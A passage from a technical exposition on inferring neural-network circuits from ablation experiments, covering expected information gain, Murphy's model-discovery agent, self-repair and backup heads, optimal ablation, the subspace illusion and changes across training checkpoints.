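| Random share | Only by luck | The share |

Worst-case criteria help when probabilities are unreliable, but not when the true mechanism is missing from the list of hypotheses. Adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", draws attention to experiments for which the listed hypotheses all predict the same result, but it can't supply the missing hypothesis.

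The closest evidence from real networks comes from Khanzadeh and colleagues, who got false guarantees for digit networks when no candidate account was right. Also testing a prediction that the surviving accounts shared might have caught some of those errors.

### Letting the list grow

Murphy's Model Discovery Agent (MDA) adds hypotheses during the experiment. Each hypothesis is a formula or simulator with unknown parameters. Murphy distinguishes this open setting, in which the truth may lie outside the current list of hypotheses, from the usual closed one. Each round has five steps.

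1. Fit every model in the current pool to all the data so far.
2. Give each model a weight that rises with its fit and falls with its number of parameters, and scale the weights to add up to 1.
3. Run the experiment on which the weighted models disagree most.
4. Check the leading model's predictions against the results.
5. If its typical error is above a threshold, ask a language model to propose new models, fit them to all the data, recompute the weights and drop the weakest.

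Murphy measures disagreement by the variance of the models' predictions,

$$V(e) = \sum_m p(m)\,\big(\mu_m(e) - \bar\mu(e)\big)^2$$

where $p(m)$ is the weight of model $m$, $\mu_m(e)$ is its predicted outcome, and $\bar\mu(e)$ is the weighted average of the predictions. If the noise is the same for every experiment, ranking by $V$ is the same as ranking by an upper bound on EIG. The two can still disagree, because EIG can't exceed the entropy over the models, while $V$ has no limit. One improbable model with an extreme prediction can therefore raise $V$ a great deal.

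Murphy tested MDA on 57 simulated enzyme reactions. The task was to find the law relating a reaction's speed to seven conditions, such as temperature and acidity. MDA started with nine known laws and up to 12 proposals from the language model GPT-5.6-Luna. Nine of the reactions followed one of the known laws, and the other 48 followed combinations that were not among them.

After 15 measurements, MDA's pass rate for predicting new conditions accurately was 33 percentage points higher than that of a version restricted to the nine known laws. On the 48 reactions outside the original list, the difference was 40 points. On the other nine, both versions passed every time, so adding hypotheses did no harm when the true law was already on the list. The comparison combines the language model's first proposals with its later ones, so it can't show how much the revisions contributed.

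On 12 of the reactions, choosing experiments by disagreement also reduced the squared error after 15 measurements to 31% of the error with random experiments (95% interval 13% to 70%). Sloman and colleagues found what looks like the opposite, but they used a fixed model class, while Murphy's could grow. Murphy reports results for a fixed class only with selection by disagreement, so his results don't show whether the growing class made that selection safe. A direct test would run both selection rules with a fixed class and with a growing one.

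Passing the test also doesn't require finding the mechanism. For one reaction, MDA's law passed even though it was the true formula multiplied by three unnecessary factors. Murphy says that he evaluates predictions, not the recovery of a unique true mechanism.

Having the right mechanisms on the list is of limited use if the researcher works out their predictions incorrectly. Murphy separated this problem from that of a missing mechanism in another experiment, using simulated neurons whose ion channels open and close at random. He gave four versions of MDA the same candidate mechanisms and data, but two of them treated the neuron as deterministic. Those two predicted the results of new experiments much less accurately. For one neuron, the error was 7.41 with a deterministic version and 0.38 with one that modelled the randomness, although these two versions also differed in how they estimated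 parameters.

MDA would not automatically find the backup head. The pool has no catch-all hypothesis, so its weights always add up to 1, even if every model is wrong. If MDA started with the four two-head hypotheses, they would all predict the same result for the double ablation, so its $V$ would be 0. "Either suffices" would also pass the check after both single ablations, so MDA would not prompt the language model for new ideas.

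Running the double ablation might not help at first either. The check Murphy describes takes the median error over all the experiments so far, which is 0 after two correct predictions and one failure. He acknowledges that the median can delay new proposals after a single informative failure. For circuits, it would be safer to trigger a revision whenever a reliable result contradicts every hypothesis, even if the average fit is good.

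The weights in MDA are not proper posterior probabilities because the language model proposes each new formula, and sometimes the permitted range of its parameters, after seeing the data. Murphy notes that narrowing the range around a good fit can inflate a model's apparent support. He suggests fixing the ranges in advance or judging new proposals only on later data. A circuit researcher who adds "A with C as a backup" after seeing the double ablation has the same problem. That result inspired the hypothesis, so it can't also count as independent support for it. Ablating A and C together would be a fair test.

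*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) describes a similar system, which repeatedly uses a language model to propose models, scores them with Bayesian methods and chooses the next experiment. The system can change the form of the model, but each task has a fixed type of likelihood, such as a normal distribution, so a wrong assumption about the noise would remain however many models the system proposed.

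## When the intervention changes the mechanism

Every likelihood in the earlier examples assumes that an ablation removes what a component contributes and leaves the rest of the network working as before. This assumption can fail within a single run, because later components compensate for the missing contribution or because the replacement value puts the network into a state it never reaches without intervention. Results can also go out of date, since further training changes the weights.

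Suppose a researcher thinks head A is equally likely to matter or not, and assumes that ablating it breaks the behaviour with probability 0.9 if it matters and 0.1 if it doesn't. The table shows the EIG if one of these probabilities is wrong.

| What the ablation does | Chance of a break if A matters | Chance of a break if A doesn't matter | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only removes A's contribution | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.531 bits |
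| Also leads later heads to make up for the loss | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.047 bits |
| Also disrupts the run through the replacement value | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.147 bits |

A researcher who keeps using the first row misjudges the results as well as the EIG. When later heads make up for the loss, the researcher treats each survival as 9 to 1 evidence that A doesn't matter, although the correct ratio is 1.3 to 1. When the replacement value disrupts the run, they treat each break as 9 to 1 evidence that A matters, although the correct ratio is 1.8 to 1.

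### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In the Mary and John task, Wang and colleagues came across self-repair, in which later components partly or fully take over from an ablated one. When they knocked out the name movers in GPT-2 Small, other heads copied the name instead. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their prompts, the intact model's logit difference in favor of the right name was 2.57, and removing all three name movers lowered it only to 2.29. Eight backup heads had raised their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their ordinary outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

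*Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39% of the self-repair in this task to two of the heads that lower the correct answer's logit. These heads suppress a name that earlier heads have promoted, so they suppress it less when the name movers are removed. The backup heads instead attend more to the correct name, because the name movers' output normally reduces their attention to it.

McGrath and colleagues gave the phenomenon its other name, the Hydra effect, in 2023, after ablating whole layers of a language model on factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then looked for it in single heads and on ordinary text. They started from a head's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, leaving out anything later components do with that output. Self-repair is the part of the lost direct effect that doesn't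 show up in the final logit:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several families of models, including in a test of Pythia-1B on a million tokens. It was incomplete on average, but on individual tokens it ranged from almost nothing to more than the whole direct effect, so ablating a helpful head sometimes made the right answer more likely. A researcher therefore can't correct the likelihood by assuming that a fixed share of every effect, such as 70%, is repaired.

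### Why later components respond when no weight changes

An ablation changes the contents of the residual stream but not the model's weights. Later components compute the same functions on different inputs, so their outputs differ too. A head that adds little to the answer in an ordinary run may therefore supply most of it in an ablated one.

LayerNorm is the simplest example, because it involves no takeover at all. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter, and dividing by the smaller number scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda express the change in the correct token's logit as

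$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

where $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it. If the logit was 15, the head's direct effect was 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. More than half of the head's contribution seems to have come back, although no other component has taken over its function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but call this a rough figure because they had to cap extreme values.

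Some neurons also subtract part of what an earlier head has written. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron that responds to it takes away 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often did much of this self-repair, but not always the same ones. After they ablated one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

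### A fixed response or a backup that switches on

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, 2026) argue that subtraction of this kind is the general explanation, and that nothing switches on when a component is removed. A single ablation can't test this because it shows the response at only one point, so they gradually changed an earlier component's activation and measured how a later component responded.

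Their task was to judge factual statements true or false, and each statement had a partner with the opposite answer. In each of four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. Write $a$ for such a neuron's activation on one statement, $a'$ for its activation on the partner, $m$ for the midpoint between them, and $v$ for the value the researcher sets. The dose is

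$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron alone, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the partner's value. Ahmad and colleagues found that the contribution of a later component $r$ to the right verdict was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Suppose $\text{own}_r$ is 0 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.4. Then $r$ lowers the right verdict's lead by 0.4 in an ordinary run and contributes nothing at a dose of 0. Ablating the neuron at that dose therefore produces 0.4 of apparent repair, even though $r$ responds to the neuron as it always does.

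Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two others with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. In the Mary and John circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven had negative slopes.

The dose also helps explain why different ablations give different results. If a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, setting it to zero gives the true statement a dose of −2. This pushes the activation well past its value on the false statement, rather than just removing the signal for "true". Mean ablation comes close to a dose of 0 on average, but not for every pair.

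If Ahmad and colleagues are right, a researcher can measure $\gamma_r$ and include the expected repair in the likelihood. But their evidence comes mainly from one task and from averages over hundreds of statements, whereas Rushing and Nanda described noise in individual tokens of ordinary text, so both findings could be correct. Ahmad and colleagues also attribute at most 4.5% of the response to LayerNorm, but that figure may not apply to ablations, because an ablation usually shortens the residual stream and swapping an activation for its partner's value need not.

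*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar opposition between whole layers in ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had written. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and removing the output sometimes made the next layer write in the missing direction instead. But the pattern was absent from GPT-2, where the backup heads are best documented, so it can't explain the backup heads there.

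Self-repair also depends on what the researcher removes. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) studied models that make predictions from tables of data and found that one of them typically did not recover its performance after changes to the early layers. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations in a vision model to random disturbances of the same size and found that compensation depended on the content of the ablated block, not the size of the disturbance.

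### Backups that single ablations miss

Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup head can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant head. When they match, measuring these on the intact model has an expected information gain (EIG) of 0 bits about whether a candidate head is a backup or irrelevant. Removing the main heads first and then ablating the candidate can have an EIG of 1 bit about the same question.

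Conditional co-ablation ablates each candidate head twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and scores the head by how much its effect grows when they are removed. In the Mary and John task, this score ranked a documented backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single ablation. Scoring all 141 candidates takes 284 evaluations, whereas an exhaustive search of GPT-2 Small would have to test 10,296 pairs of heads.

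The backups responded specifically to the loss of the name movers. Gong and colleagues found 16 other sets of three heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage. With these sets, the figure fell from 94% to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The score agreed in direction with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Researchers must also already know the main heads to use the method.

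Replacing more heads can even do less damage. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) reports that replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small with their values on prompts with unrelated names lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 heads in the published circuit lowered it by about 4.7. A group test that treats a weak response as proof that the group contains nothing important would fail here, as MechaRule's searches on wrong answers did.

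### States the network never reaches

An intervention can also mislead when nothing repairs the damage, because the network may respond to an artificial activation in a way it never responds to a natural one. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily interventions produce artificial activations. Suppose the natural activations for one kind of input fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They prove that patching coordinates eventually produces such points for almost every shape of natural region. They also measured divergence from natural activations in three methods used on real models, including interchange interventions with trained alignment maps.

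A divergence in a direction that has no effect on later layers leaves the output unchanged, and Grant and colleagues call it harmless for most claims about the network's overall computation. They call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive in ordinary runs of that kind but affects the output under the intervention. Whether a divergence is harmful depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

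Their example is a small network that chooses class A when at least one of three hidden units is active. Natural inputs from class A always activate the first or second unit, and natural inputs from class B activate none. The researcher subtracts the average class B activation from the average class A activation and adds the result to a class B activation, hoping to make the network choose A.

1. The natural class B activation is (0, 0, 1, 0).
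2. The average difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), so the patched activation is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5).
3. The third unit is active only if the first two numbers add up to more than the last two. Here they add up to 1 and the last two to 0.5, so it becomes active.
4. The first two units stay inactive. The network chooses class A, but only because of a unit that no natural input activates.

The result matches the researcher's prediction, so it raises the probability of the hypothesis, but it shows nothing about how the network normally recognises class A. The patch can also have effects that this test doesn't reveal. In an extended version of the network, the same patch makes the network choose a third class when a separate context signal reaches a level that wouldn't cause that choice in an ordinary run.

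Grant and colleagues reduce divergence by adding a penalty to the training of an alignment map. It penalizes the distance between each patched activation and an average of natural activations that have the intended values of the algorithm's variables. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. On an artificial task, training with the penalty instead of the usual training on outputs reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Maps trained this way also worked better on classes they hadn't been trained on.

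Grant and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy also reduces harmless divergence and can't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. The remedy uses the hypothesis under test to determine which natural activations a patched activation should resemble, so two rival hypotheses about the algorithm would lead to different corrections.

### Optimal ablation

A researcher who ablates a whole head has no alignment map to retrain, but can choose the replacement value more carefully. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement does damage. Deletion removes information about the input, and the researcher wants to measure the effect of this removal. Spoofing inserts misleading information, either by making the network treat the input as a different one or by giving later components a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

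Every replacement that doesn't depend on the input deletes the same information, so Li and Janson choose the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{X}\big[L\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)\big]$$

$M(X)$ is the intact model's output on input $X$, $M_A(X,a)$ is its output when component $A$ has the value $a$, and $L$ measures how much the two outputs differ. In practice, the search for $a$ starts from the mean and proceeds by gradient descent.

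Zero, mean and resample ablation all do at least as much damage as ablation with the best constant. Zero and the mean are constants, so the search includes them. Resample ablation draws its value at random, so its expected damage is an average over constants, which can't be lower than the damage from the best one. Any extra damage from these methods must therefore come from spoofing.

Li and Janson compared the methods on every attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 Small in the Mary and John task. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components agreed with the ranking from a replacement designed for this task, which takes the activation from the same sentence with different names.

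| Replacement | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with same-sentence replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, 89% of the damage from zero ablation came from the choice of zero as the replacement value rather than from the missing information. For mean ablation, the figure was 67%. Treating all the damage as evidence of importance would therefore make the likelihood badly wrong for many components.

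Li and Janson's optimal ablation could still activate a hidden pathway, because $a^*$ need not be a value the network ever produces. It also doesn't prevent self-repair and may increase it, because the value that does the least damage may be the one that makes the backup heads respond most. The method can thus reduce false breaks but produce more false survivals.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov and colleagues described a related problem in 2023. Swapping activations along one direction can change the output as predicted even though the network doesn't use that direction to carry the variable. Grant and colleagues explain that this can happen when the direction combines a part that has no effect on later layers with a dormant part, which never varies across ordinary inputs but would affect the output if it did.

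Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when the answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every ordinary input, but a negative value would shift the network's output towards "John".

| What the researcher swaps | Activation before | Activation after | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | no change |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | no change |
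| The diagonal direction between them | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | moves towards "John" |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | no change |

Swapping the value along the diagonal changes the output only because it changes the dormant coordinate, which makes the diagonal appear to carry the name. Swapping both coordinates of the plane reveals the mistake, because it has no effect on the output. The parasite feature in the verb-agreement model was similar, except that the model normally used its second direction.

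Ahmad and colleagues note that a later paper contests the claim about subspace patching. A direction can be right even if later layers ignore part of it. If the second coordinate also switched between 1 and −1 when the name changed, the diagonal swap would change (1, 1) to (−1, −1), a natural activation, and the diagonal would encode the name. The researcher therefore has to check whether the part that affects the output varies in ordinary runs.

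### When training changes the weights

Further training between experiments can also change a network's mechanism. Patrawala and colleagues examined seven training checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights, from each of three OLMo language models. In OLMo 7B, the opposition between adjacent layers was absent 5% of the way through training. It had appeared in the middle layers by 21%, then spread and strengthened. The same ablation could therefore trigger much more compensation in a late checkpoint than in an early one. But Patrawala and colleagues measured a general pattern, and a particular circuit might change sooner, later or not at all.

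Instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests, seems to have preserved at least one form of compensation by later components. Ahmad and colleagues found the same compensation in their four models before and after this training. This evidence covers one true-or-false task, and other kinds of fine-tuning might have different effects.

Old results remain valid for the old weights. To use them for a new checkpoint, a researcher needs a probability $\rho$ that the mechanism has stayed the same. One simple way to form the new prior is

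$$p_\text{new}(h) = \rho\, p_\text{old}(h) + (1-\rho)\, p_0(h)$$

where $p_\text{old}$ is the old posterior and $p_0$ is the prior the researcher would have used without the earlier experiments. Suppose the old posterior gave "A alone carries the behaviour" a probability of 0.97 and the other three accounts of the two heads 0.01 each. If $\rho$ is 0.8 and $p_0$ is uniform, the first account now has a probability of 0.826 and each of the others 0.058. Without noise, ablating A again has an EIG of 0.52 bits. A researcher who reused the old posterior unchanged would calculate 0.14 bits and might never repeat the test.

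An old posterior can serve as a prior without this correction only if the weights haven't changed or new tests show that the mechanism hasn't. Even then, the likelihoods may need updating. A threshold such as "half the usual logit difference" has to use the new checkpoint's usual value, and a stronger compensating response makes survival more likely even if the main mechanism is the same.

### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

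Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers should state the assumptions on which their causal claims depend. For activation patching they list three:

- Circuit completeness: the targeted components account for all the causal pathways.
- Pathway exclusivity: patching doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits.
- Metric sufficiency: the measured outcome reflects the causal property of interest.

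A backup head can violate both circuit completeness and pathway exclusivity. Hidden pathways and the subspace illusion violate pathway exclusivity. The list doesn't cover changes in the weights, so a researcher who reuses old results should add persistence as a fourth assumption.

Lin and Liu checked ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. None tested whether its causal claim could be false, though three had a partial check. Five treated a validation score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without saying what would justify that inference. Three others discussed such a score with caveats, and two clearly distinguished the score from the causal claim.

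Lin and Liu chose these papers by hand and only one person coded them, so we can't tell from the counts how common the problem is. A follow-up with two coders found no dedicated section in any of 30 papers, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details, so they couldn't tell what was in the main text. Requiring a dedicated section may also be too strict. Wang and colleagues' paper, Lin and Liu's main example, has no such section, but it reports the backup heads and so describes a failure of pathway exclusivity without using the term.

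### Testing the premise

A researcher can test for self-repair by ablating a head twice, once normally and once with all later components held at their outputs from the intact run. If the behaviour survives the normal ablation but breaks when the later components can't respond, one of them was compensating. This would expose the hidden third head that ordinary EIG missed, even if the researcher didn't know which head it was. The test works best for heads that write directly to the output, as name movers do. For a head that acts through later components, holding those components fixed also blocks its normal effect. The ablation and the held outputs may also form a combination that never occurs naturally.

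Patching in both directions gives another warning sign. Write $Y_{11}$ for the outcome of the clean run, $Y_{00}$ for the corrupted run, $Y_{01}$ for the clean run with one component corrupted, and $Y_{10}$ for the corrupted run with that component restored. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the interaction as

$$\text{INT} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

This is the difference between the damage from corrupting the component and the benefit from restoring it. For an OR gate, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so a negative value suggests a backup. Averaging over prompts can hide interactions of opposite sign, so the researcher should calculate the difference for each prompt.

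The choice of corrupted prompt affects the interaction too. In GPT-2 Small, the two directions gave almost the same ranking of heads when the prompts differed only in which name was repeated, with a correlation of 0.92. With unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.51 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found almost no interaction in 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from hand-written programs. Such models are common benchmarks because their circuits are known, but a method can do well on them even if it can't handle interactions.

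If the two directions disagree, joint ablations can show which components depend on one another. Conditional co-ablation is one way to choose which components to ablate together. The researcher should also ablate other sets that do similar damage, because a large disturbance could change many heads' effects for unrelated reasons.

Using several replacement values helps to detect spoofing. In the third row of the opening table, one break raises the probability that A matters from 0.5 to only 0.64. Repeating the same kind of ablation on fresh prompts then has an EIG of 0.14 bits. Switching to a replacement that causes false breaks only 10% of the time has an EIG of 0.49 bits, if its errors are independent of the first one's. The researcher can also vary the dose, as Ahmad and colleagues did, to see whether a later component responds gradually or only above some threshold.

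For a model still in training, the researcher can repeat a small fixed set of these experiments at every checkpoint. Twenty ablations at each of seven checkpoints come to 140, compared with the 10,440 single and double ablations at just one checkpoint. The set should include both single and joint ablations. A backup head could become the main one between checkpoints without changing any of the model's ordinary answers, so checking those answers alone isn't enough.
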